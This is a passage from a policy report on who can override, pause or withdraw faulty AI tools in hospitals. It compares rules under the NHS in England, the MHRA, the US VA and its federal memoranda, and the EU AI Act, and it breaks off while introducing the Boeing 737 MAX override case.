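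A hospital should have evidence that the problem is gone before it brings the tool back. CHAI's development cycle includes a "silent evaluation" before launch, in which the software runs on real patients but clinicians do not see its results. A hospital could repeat that step after a repair. For the dialysis problem, it would check the repaired alert specifically on dialysis patients, since the tool's overall accuracy hardly changed when it failed for them.

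### Protection for staff who override or report

Nurses may fear discipline for overriding an alert, or a reputation for causing trouble if they report it. Some older state laws offer protection, though they were not written with AI in mind. California's Health and Safety Code bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who report concerns about the quality of care. Texas goes further for nurses by barring employers from punishing those who refuse to do something that would breach their professional duties, provided they give that reason when they refuse.

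The Texas law is well suited to a refusal like Adam Hart's in Nevada, because a Texas nurse in his position could say that giving the patient fluids would violate her duty to keep the patient safe. The law is less useful for a routine override. If a nurse doubts an alert and waits ten minutes to reassess the patient, her employer may call the delay poor performance, and she may struggle to show that following the alert would have been misconduct.

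California's law protects the report, which is the step that matters more for other patients, but it cannot make the hospital act on it. Neither law protects a clinician from a malpractice claim if the clinician departs from an alert that was right and the patient is harmed. Toro-Tobon and colleagues described the fear of such a claim in the case of the thyroid nodule. A hospital can reduce this fear somewhat by stating in its policy that staff may depart from an alert and by recording their reasons, which would later help show that the decision was careful.

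California's SB 1120 settles who makes an insurer's coverage decisions. A bedside nurse's problem is different because she already has the professional duty to decide. She needs assurance that she will not lose her job for using her judgement.

### When a developer retires the underlying model

Many newer hospital products, such as documentation and triage tools, send text to a large language model developed by a company other than the product's supplier. The developer can end the service for everyone who depends on the model, including hospitals with which it has no contract.

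In January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model it had released in 2024. It had told developers the date about six months earlier and recommended a newer model, so a supplier that read the notice had time to switch its product over. The decision was Anthropic's alone, and a hospital could not have overruled it to keep such a model in service.

A vendor that switches models may keep its product running, but the product then needs testing again. The new model may write better summaries on average and still omit a drug allergy that the old one caught. The joint guidance recommends that vendors tell the people who monitor a tool about model changes, so that the hospital can run an unplanned performance check. Without notice, clinicians might not realize that a different model is producing the advice, since the screen and product name might stay the same.

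A sudden suspension would be harder to manage. If a developer switched off a model overnight because of a security problem, the supplier might have no tested replacement. Even if the decision was justified, a ward could be without its usual notes or alerts the next morning. The hospital could not choose the timing, but it would need the same fallback that it should have prepared for a pause of its own.

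The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, a council that coordinates the health sector's security work, warns that healthcare organisations often cannot see all the AI components in their products. These components can come from subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source software. HSCC says that this makes it harder to coordinate a response when a model fails. Two tools from different suppliers could stop on the same day if both relied on the same model, so a hospital would need to record each tool's underlying model as well as its name, and require suppliers to say when the model changes.

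## Rules in the English NHS and the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Private hospitals in the United States largely decide for themselves who may suspend an AI tool. The National Health Service (NHS) in England and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres for former members of the armed forces, follow central rules. NHS organisations are expected to assess the safety of their software before using it. The VA must follow a White House memorandum that requires agencies to stop using certain AI if they have not put safeguards in place. Both sets of rules specify who checks an output more clearly than who switches off a faulty tool.

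### Two safety standards for health software

The NHS has had clinical safety standards for software since 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them, such as hospital trusts, general practices and social care providers. The current versions date from 2018.

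Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, and a set of safety records. The hazard log lists the ways a system could harm a patient, the possible causes, and the measures that reduce the risk. The safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

One hazard of a tool that drafts consultation notes is that it could omit a drug allergy, either because the audio was poor or because the AI model left the allergy out of its summary. Another doctor might then prescribe the drug. The manufacturer can test for such omissions, and the hospital can require clinicians to check each draft and confirm allergies in a separate field. The hospital needs its own hazard log because the manufacturer cannot know how rushed the hospital's clinics are or whether its record system displays allergies from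 earlier visits.

Under DCB0160, this work continues after launch. The organisation records safety incidents and reconsiders the safety case when the system changes. The standard also covers decommissioning, because removing a system can create new hazards, for instance if staff can no longer find information stored in it.

### Whether the clinical safety officer can stop a system

In the questionnaire for its review of the standards, NHS England describes the officer as someone who reviews risks, makes sure the organisation manages them before deployment, and gives "clinical sign-off" that staff can use the technology safely. The officer can therefore delay a launch by withholding sign-off, at least in an organisation that follows the standard.

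Once the system is running, the officer mainly advises. DCB0160 makes top management responsible for staffing and resourcing safety work and gives the officer no separate power to switch a system off. She can raise a hazard's risk rating, report that the safety case no longer holds and urge the executives to act. A trust could authorise her to suspend a tool, but it would have to do so in its own policy.

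This arrangement is reasonable for a hospital's electronic records, because switching them off could harm more patients than a fault in one screen, and an executive can see whether the wards have enough staff to work on paper. A note-taking tool is much easier to do without, so the same caution is less justified. A trust could let the officer pause tools that staff can easily do without, and require an executive's agreement to pause the rest.

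The standards also have less legal force than NHS England's term "mandatory" suggests. According to its supporting information, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which means they must consider the standards seriously but need not follow them in every case. Parliament has since strengthened the law so that new standards can carry a duty to comply (since July 2025) and that duty can extend to IT providers (since February 2026). The 2018 versions carry only the duty to have regard until NHS England revises them.

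NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted to keep mandatory risk management. Participants said that the standards did not adequately cover AI, that monitoring after launch should be stronger, and that the means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether the officer's role should remain, whether it should be defined further, and whether officers needed protected time or more support from senior leaders. It did not ask directly whether an officer should be able to suspend a system.

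### The 2025 warning about note-taking tools

Ambient scribes, also called ambient voice technology, record a consultation, transcribe it and usually draft a summary. In June 2025, NHS England tried to stop the use of products that did not meet its standards. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), which summarises a report by the Health Service Journal.

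The instruction went to every NHS organisation, and each was responsible for carrying it out. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, lists the required steps. Practices had to stop using any tool that did not meet the standards, and complete a clinical safety assessment under DCB0160 before deploying a tool. NHS England also warned that the local organisation or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product. This gave practices a strong reason to comply without NHS England having to disable any tools.

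Missing compliance was the trigger for stopping, so a practice did not need to find a bad note first. This is quicker than waiting for harm, but it can remove a tool that works well. Essex LMC reported that GPs had uneven access to products that appeared compliant, because NHS digital teams were slow to approve some suppliers' connections to GP record systems. Some of the delay in getting a safe tool was therefore outside the practice's and the supplier's control.

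On 16 January 2026, NHS England launched a national registry of 19 suppliers of AI notetaking tools (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). The suppliers certify themselves. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that NHS England makes only preliminary checks that a supplier's evidence is complete, and does not endorse any of the products. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* places "all assurance and decision-making" with the local organisation. A supplier's presence on the registry is therefore not proof to a hospital that its product is accurate.

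That second version of the guidance applied the safety standards to scribes. Organisations were to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, have users approve each output, and audit notes after launch using data collected independently of the manufacturer. A pilot could last up to four months, but the supplier still had to follow the rules during it. The guidance did not specify who should suspend a tool if audit results were poor.

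NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells individual clinicians to check that their organisation has approved the product and find out what rules apply before they first record. A doctor who dislikes an approved scribe can usually write the note herself, but she should not switch to an app of her own choosing.

### What the medicines and devices regulator can order

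The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, it can serve a compliance notice that requires a company to correct a breach, a suspension notice that stops the supply of a device for up to six months, or a safety notice that restricts a device's availability to protect health. As in the United States, the manufacturer normally carries out any recall or software correction. The MHRA can also send hospitals a national safety alert listing actions they must take.

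The notices apply only to medical devices, and in July 2026 the MHRA decided that many scribes do not qualify. The agency classifies a product by its intended purpose, which it judges from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising (MHRA, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026).

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
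| Organises information from the consultation into medication or problem lists for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Produces the same summary, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments, with a disclaimer | Yes |
| Saves notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself | Yes |

Two products with identical software can therefore differ in whether they are regulated as medical devices, because one company makes a bolder claim. A disclaimer does not exempt a company from regulation if its sales material promises medical benefits. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of invented information through design before relying on warnings. But if a company accurately describes its product as a plain summariser, the MHRA cannot serve a device notice on the company because the product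 omitted an allergy.

This reversed earlier NHS advice. The second version of NHS England's guidance said that a tool that used generative AI to summarise would probably be a device, and the registry required at least Class I registration, the lowest risk class. NHS England published a third version on 29 July 2026, the same day as the MHRA's decision.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. The college argues that a summariser can influence treatment, even if its maker calls it administrative, because it selects what is important enough to include. The college expects responsibility for omissions to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. Its digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, warns that failures could lead to more restrictive rules later.

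The MHRA's position is easier to defend for a transcript than for a summary. A clinician reading a transcript can spot a garbled drug name, but to notice an omission from a summary, she has to remember what the patient said or check the transcript. Class I registration would not have guaranteed accuracy, since manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance. Without registration, the NHS mainly loses the regulator's power to act against the supplier and the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor the product as a device.

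NHS England and the MHRA set out their expectations of trusts in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). Users remain responsible for checking outputs before anyone relies on them. Boards should ensure that staff know how to report incidents, that someone monitors risks, and that contracts let the organisation address poor performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The two bodies warn about automation bias but do not ask boards to name a person who can switch the tool off.

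### The White House memorandum

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, but kept much of its structure. In December 2025 the budget office added M-26-04, which sets terms for buying large language models and leaves the safeguards in M-25-21 in place.

The main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Diagnosis and treatment are among the uses presumed to be high-impact. A tool can still be high-impact if a human reviews its output. England's approach to scribes differs, since the MHRA's examples of products outside device law all have a clinician reviewing the output.

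For each high-impact use, an agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, offer people a way to challenge decisions, and seek feedback from users. It must also provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency could partly meet the oversight duty by letting a doctor reject a recommendation for her patient. The duty does not require giving her any power over the tool's use elsewhere.

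The agency as a whole has a separate duty to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. Agencies had a year from the memorandum's publication, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. This is a strong form of institutional authority, because the agency has to act even if no user has complained. But the duty applies only when a use fails to meet those practices. A tool that passed its tests and has a monitoring plan could still produce bad notes, and the agency would then have to stop using it only if the agency did not respond adequately to what the monitoring found.

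The agency's chief AI officer, but not a bedside clinician or hospital director, may waive one or more of the practices for a particular use after consulting other relevant officials. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to the budget office, and can revoke them.

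The same officer is responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI. That may help the officer understand what the agency would lose in a shutdown, but it creates the kind of conflict that Joyce and colleagues warned hospitals about. Reporting waivers to the budget office gives someone outside the department a chance to question them.

### What VA's inspector general found

VA's 2024 inventory listed more than 200 uses of AI, and the department classed most of them as affecting safety or rights under the earlier memorandum. In 2025 it published a plan for complying with M-25-21. It also gave staff general-purpose chat tools, which are harder to classify because the same tool can draft a meeting agenda and summarise a patient's history.

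In January 2026, VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a preliminary memorandum on the use of generative AI chat tools in patient care at the Veterans Health Administration, VA's healthcare arm. The office examined two authorised tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians could enter patient information into either tool and use the generated text in documentation or to support medical decisions.

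The inspector general found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. The health administration's work on AI depended on informal cooperation between the acting head of VA's National AI Institute and the department's chief AI officer. They had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, which collects and analyses safety problems across VA's hospitals, when they authorised the chat tools for clinical use. The inspector general warned that generated text can omit or invent facts, and that without a standard process VA could not reliably detect patterns and improve the tools.

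The memorandum found that a process was missing. It was not designed to measure how often the tools made mistakes or harmed patients, and it made no formal recommendations because the results were preliminary.

VA responded publicly that clinicians used AI only for support and that its staff always made the decisions about patient care. If that is accurate, it addresses a concern about chatbots making decisions alone, but not the inspector general's question about how VA would notice the same mistake at several hospitals.

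VA relied on individual review of the two chat tools. The department had the authority to withdraw either one at any time, but without a record of the tools' errors, its leaders had little basis for deciding whether they should.

### A missing allergy in both systems

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a scribe, and the new version sometimes omits allergies that patients mention. In one hospital, 100 clinicians each see 20 patients a day. Patients mention a drug allergy in 40 of these 2,000 consultations (2%), and the tool leaves the allergy out of 12 of the 40 notes (30%). Clinicians notice and correct half of the omissions, so six incomplete notes enter the records each day.

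Each clinician would receive a draft with an omission about once every eight working days and notice one about once every 17. If the hospital compared the drafts with the approved notes, it would find only the six omissions a day that clinicians had corrected. To find the other six, someone would need to check the notes against the recording or transcript. Under Essex LMC's requirements, suppliers should automatically delete patient session data unless the law requires them to keep it. This protects privacy, but the hospital has to arrange its audit before the supplier deletes the data.

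| Action | English NHS | VA |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct one note** | The clinician who reviews and approves it | The clinician who reviews and signs it |
| **Switch the tool off at one site** | A trust executive, or someone the trust has authorised; in general practice, the partners who run the practice | The medical centre's leaders can tell staff to stop; VA's central IT office may have to remove access |
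| **Switch it off nationally** | The supplier can disable it; NHS England can tell organisations to stop; the MHRA can suspend supply only if it is a medical device | The department's leaders, acting through the chief AI officer and central IT office; the supplier can also disable it |

In England, the clinician should correct the note and report the omission through the hospital's incident system, which feeds a national database. The clinical safety officer would update the hazard log and advise pausing or restricting the tool. If the executives agree, they can act the same day, provided they can disable the tool and the contract allows it. Other trusts would keep using it until they received an alert from the supplier, NHS England or the national database.

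NHS England could then send a warning like the one in June 2025, or a national patient safety alert, which organisations have to act on. Either would reach every trust, but each trust would still have to carry out the instruction. NHS England can also control a supplier's access to some national systems. Withdrawing that access might stop the tool from filing notes, but a doctor could still generate a note and paste it into the record. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers, could act against a trust that used technology unsafely, but it has no powers over the supplier.

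VA can act more directly across the country because it is a single department with a central IT organisation. The M-25-21 duty to discontinue would apply only if VA treated the scribe as high-impact and had not met the minimum practices. VA might argue that the scribe is not high-impact because a draft note is not a principal basis for treatment. It could still choose to withdraw the tool, just as a trust can stop using software that is not a medical device. The chief AI officer could also waive a minimum practice, but a waiver would not make the notes accurate or prevent the department from stopping the tool for another reason.

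Either service has to weigh the lost time before it switches the scribe off. NHS England estimates that these tools could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, which at this hospital would be 67 to 100 hours of clinicians' time a day. Without that saving, tired doctors writing notes by hand might make omissions of their own. Some might also turn to unapproved apps, which NHS England's guidance already warns about.

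Restricting the scribe would lose less than pausing it. The hospital could exclude allergies from the scribe's task, require clinicians to enter them separately before signing, and keep using the scribe for the rest of the note. If the record system cannot enforce that step, the hospital has to rely on 100 people to remember it in 2,000 consultations a day, and a short pause until the supplier restores the earlier model would be safer.

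## How the EU AI Act divides the powers

NHS England's 2025 warning and the White House memorandum told organisations to stop using tools that lacked required safeguards. The EU's AI Act also requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system it has reason to think may be dangerous, even if all the paperwork is in order. The duty falls on the organisation, and the Act does not specify which person inside a hospital, agency or bank must decide.

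High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job applications. The second involves products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Most AI tools that help diagnose patients from scans belong to this second group.

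No organisation has to meet the high-risk duties yet, so this section can examine their wording but not how organisations apply them. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

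The European Commission's online text of the Act includes Article 14 on human oversight, Article 20 on corrective action by providers, Article 26 on deployers, Article 74 on supervision and Article 79 on systems that present a risk. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check products on sale.

| Holder and power | Trigger | Deadline | Whom the holder must inform |
|---|---|---|---|
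| **Overseer:** disregard, override or reverse an output (Article 14(4)(d)) | The overseer's judgement in a particular situation | None | Nobody |
| **Overseer:** interrupt the system (Article 14(4)(e)) | None given | None | Nobody |
| **Deployer:** suspend use (Article 26(5)) | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | "Without undue delay" for informing others; none given for suspending | The provider or distributor, and the authority |
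| **Provider:** correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20(1)) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Immediately | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and the provider's EU representative |
| **Authority:** order correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 79(2)) | An evaluation finds that a risky system breaches the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | The body that certified the system; the Commission and other countries if the breach crosses borders |
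| **Authority:** prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 79(5)) | The company does not take adequate action in time | None given | The Commission and other countries |

### The overseer's override and stop button

Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Under point (d), they must also be able to reject its output "in any particular situation", which is an override. Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must enable all these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate".

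A provider can build these measures into the product or describe them for the deployer to carry out, so a system need not have a button. For an imaging tool, the procedure might be to disconnect it from the scanners. In a safe state, scans would still reach the radiologist without the AI's marks, and none would get stuck in a queue.

Point (e) does not specify how much of the system must stop. Depending on the risk, a provider might comply with a button that halts the analysis of one scan, closes the tool on one workstation or shuts it down across the hospital. It also does not require the system to stay off, so a colleague could restart it a minute later without learning why the first user stopped it.

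Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but does not list the decisions they must have authority to make. The article also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital could make every radiologist an overseer of her own cases and let only the medical director shut the tool down for everyone.

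The Act names no decision-maker or time limit for suspending a faulty system, but it is more precise about some other decisions. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police who search recorded footage for a suspect generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and must stop the search at once if the request is rejected.

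### When a deployer must suspend use

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk. The deployer does not need proof, but an ordinary error is not enough. The Act takes its definition of risk from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. That definition covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's intended purpose. If a tool's instructions disclose that it misses one fracture in 20, one more missed fracture would not meet this test, but a rise in the miss rate to one in three probably would.

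The duty to suspend also applies only when the deployer is following the instructions. If a hospital uses an adult imaging tool on children and gets poor results, it breaches a separate duty to use the system as instructed. It must stop using the tool on children, but it need not suspend correct use on adults.

The wording is less clear about a fault that affects only some patients. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system" and does not mention restricting it. In the earlier example of an alert that fails for dialysis patients, a hospital could argue that exempting those patients removes the risk. That reading seems sensible, but the hospital would need evidence that the fault affects no other patients.

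Article 26 sets no conditions for ending a suspension. A hospital may wait for the provider's findings, run its own tests or simply switch the tool back on, although it would have to suspend use again if it still had reason to suspect a risk.

The deployer has a separate duty to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. It must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report under Article 73, normally within 15 days, or within ten after a death.

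### Must oversight staff be able to deactivate the system?

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), describes overseers as having more power than the law clearly gives them. It states that oversight staff "must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate the AI system", and bases this on Articles 14 and 26(2).

The advice is largely right for a stop at the overseer's own workstation. The provider must enable overseers to interrupt the system where appropriate, and the hospital must give them the authority they need for oversight. A hospital that forbade its overseers to use the stop function would probably breach Article 26(2).

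The wording gives less support for a right to deactivate the tool across the hospital, because Article 14 does not say how widely a stop must apply and Article 26 lets the hospital decide how to organise oversight. It gives even less support for a right to "adapt" the tool. Article 14 covers intervening in a system's operation, which might include changing a setting that the provider lets users change. But under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, so a hospital would not want a single overseer to make that decision.

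Dennstädt and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not dictate a facility's internal governance. In their hypothetical example, an oncology centre uses AI to suggest treatments for breast cancer. Clinicians can override any suggestion, and a senior physician logs problems for a committee to review each month. If there are systematic errors or safety concerns, one designated clinical lead can immediately disable the suggestions while the system keeps displaying patients' data. This arrangement goes beyond the Act's minimum requirements. The Act would also allow the centre to give the power to disable suggestions to an executive.

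Article 26(5) is a better legal argument for naming someone who can suspend the tool. A hospital must suspend a tool when it has reason to suspect a dangerous fault, and it can hardly do so on a Saturday if the only person with that power is away until Monday. The hospital therefore needs someone with the power available whenever the tool is in use, although that person need not be the overseer. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching duties on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

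### What providers and authorities can do

The provider's duty under Article 20 instead arises when it suspects a breach of the Act. Missing documents could be a breach even if the system works well. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If the software runs on the provider's own servers, disabling it can cut off every hospital within minutes.

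If the provider learns that a system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also inform the authority and any notified body (an independent organisation) that certified the product. Article 20 does not require it to inform other deployers until it has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act. Another hospital could therefore keep using the tool for days while the provider looks for the cause, unless the provider or the authority chooses to warn it.

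An authority acts more slowly. Under Article 79, it must evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, but the article sets no deadline for doing so. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or sooner if another EU product law sets a shorter limit. If the company does not act adequately, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting or prohibiting sales. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

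Fifteen working days is at least three weeks, and that period follows the evaluation. The deployer can switch off a faulty tool at its own site much sooner, but the authority can act at sites where nobody has noticed a problem.

Article 79 also does not cover dangerous systems that comply with the Act, so Article 82 lets the authority require measures against the risk they pose.

The authorities' powers start before the new dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, on an unofficial website about the Act, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the amendment left the general start date unchanged. But an authority cannot find a system in breach of the high-risk requirements until they apply. For now, it can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the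 transparency rules.

The amendment moved some supervision to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office alone supervises the provider when one company or group develops both a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, and the system built on it. Exceptions include systems from financial institutions and AI in medical devices.

Two authorities could supervise an employer's recruitment assistant. The AI Office could order the developer to withdraw it, while a national authority would enforce the employer's duty to suspend its use. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to answer.

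### The rule for banks and insurers

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants is the deployer of an Annex III system. EU financial law requires banks to have internal controls, and under Article 26, complying with those rules fulfils "the monitoring obligation". The bank can also keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records.

The stronger reading is that the special rule covers only the duty to monitor, because the rule mentions only monitoring and the authority would not learn of a dangerous system through a bank's internal controls. On this reading, a bank may use its existing risk committee to monitor the system, but must still suspend use and report the risk. A bank might argue that the rule also covers the duties to suspend and report, since they appear in the same paragraph as the duty to monitor.

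Under Article 74, the bank's financial supervisor normally acts as the market surveillance authority for AI directly connected with its financial services. National supervisors of large euro-area banks should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank. Trading algorithms are not on the Annex III list and come under separate EU rules.

### Three missed fractures

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that marks fractures on X-rays and normally misses 5% of them. One day a radiologist sees ten fractures, three of which the tool has missed. She rejects its three "no fracture" results and reports the fractures herself. These are overrides under Article 14(4)(d), and she does not have to tell anyone outside the hospital.

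If misses occur independently, the chance of three or more among ten fractures is about 1.2%. If eight radiologists each work 250 such days a year, they can expect about 23 days this bad a year between them by luck alone. But the supplier updated the software overnight, and all three missed fractures were near the edge of the image, so the radiologist suspects that the new version ignores the edges of every scan.

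She can close the tool on her own screen, if the provider designed the stop function to allow this. Her colleagues would still receive its results, and they might not catch the same errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which false AI suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82% to 46%.

The hospital must act once it has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk. The Act does not settle whether one radiologist's suspicion is enough. The hospital could argue that it knew nothing until her report reached a manager. An authority could reply that the hospital knew what she knew, because it had assigned her to oversee the tool. The authority's argument seems better, because a hospital can monitor a tool only through its staff and records.

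Her report reaches the head of radiology that afternoon. He could run 40 old X-rays with known edge fractures through the new version and have an answer in about an hour. Waiting for that test would be much easier to defend than waiting for next month's committee. If the tool misses 15 of the 40, the hospital should suspend it and inform the provider and the authority. Radiologists would then read every X-ray without it and lose its help with fractures in the middle of the image.

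The provider would have to investigate at once with the hospital. If it confirmed the fault and found that the tool no longer met the Act's accuracy requirements, it would have to correct or disable the new version and inform the other hospitals. Restoring the previous version could correct the fault everywhere overnight.

If the hospital ignored her, the radiologist could complain to the authority under Article 85, and EU whistleblower law would protect her from retaliation for reporting a breach. She still could not order her colleagues to stop using the tool.

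None of these duties would apply to the tool before August 2028, and they might not apply even then. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant start date, unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too, so a hospital could buy one in 2029 without taking on the duty to suspend it. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements to old products. It ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but whether a public hospital counts as one may depend on the country.

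### What medical device law already requires

The fracture tool's manufacturer already has duties under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a device does not conform to the regulation, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the device. Article 20 of the AI Act will require much the same.

Under the regulation, a field safety corrective action is a step a manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident, such as a software repair, a recall or a warning not to use a certain feature. The manufacturer must report the action to the national authority, in advance unless the matter is urgent, and send users a field safety notice. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if there is a death or a serious public health threat.

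Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The pooled count of these incidents therefore has a legal role, but it leaves out any missed fracture that a radiologist corrects without telling anyone.

A device authority can require corrective action within a set period, and can restrict or withdraw the device if the manufacturer does not comply. Article 74 of the AI Act lets an equivalent procedure in device law replace the one in Article 79. Article 79's limit of 15 working days may therefore not apply to the fracture tool.

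The Medical Device Regulation places no general duty on hospitals to suspend use of a device. Under it, countries are to encourage health professionals to report suspected serious incidents, and national law may require more. A hospital can already choose to stop using a device. From August 2028, it will have to stop if the device contains high-risk AI covered by the AI Act and there is reason to suspect a risk.

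### Changes and guidance still to come

The July amendment allows the Commission to limit duties that overlap with product law. By 2 August 2027, it must specify which parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited for Annex I products, and it can limit them only where the product law protects people at least as well. Article 20 is an obvious candidate for limitation for medical devices, because device law already requires nearly the same corrective action. The power also covers the stop button in Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the hospital's duty to suspend.

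A larger change could remove a hospital's duty to suspend use under Article 26. In December 2025, as part of a wider revision of device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act, including Article 26, does not apply directly. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. If lawmakers later move medical devices too, a hospital's duty to suspend will depend on what they write into device law.

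The Commission also has to publish guidelines. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm alert, describes drafts on which systems count as high-risk and on the transparency rules. Guidance on combining the Act with product law is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The amendment also requires guidance on Article 26 but sets no date for it. That guidance could explain whose suspicion counts as the hospital's and whether a restriction is enough, although courts would have the final word.

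## Pilot override and fleet grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The flight-control function involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX used fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning. In both accidents, it followed those rules using a false sensor reading. The case still shows the difference between individual override and institutional control. Pilots could stop the function on their own aircraft with a pair of switches. Only airlines and regulators could ground every 737 MAX, and after the first crash they relied on pilots to use the switches instead.

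### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It used measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle then passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to lower the nose.

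The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could lower the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally. Each command could last up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

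Pilots could break this cycle with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. This stopped one run of the system without pausing it on other aircraft. It also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

### A successful override that left the fault in place

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta. Mechanics had just replaced its angle-of-attack sensor with a faulty one, according to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, his instruments disagreed with the first officer's, and the nose kept dropping. He switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by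 hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, which may have made the fault easier to diagnose.

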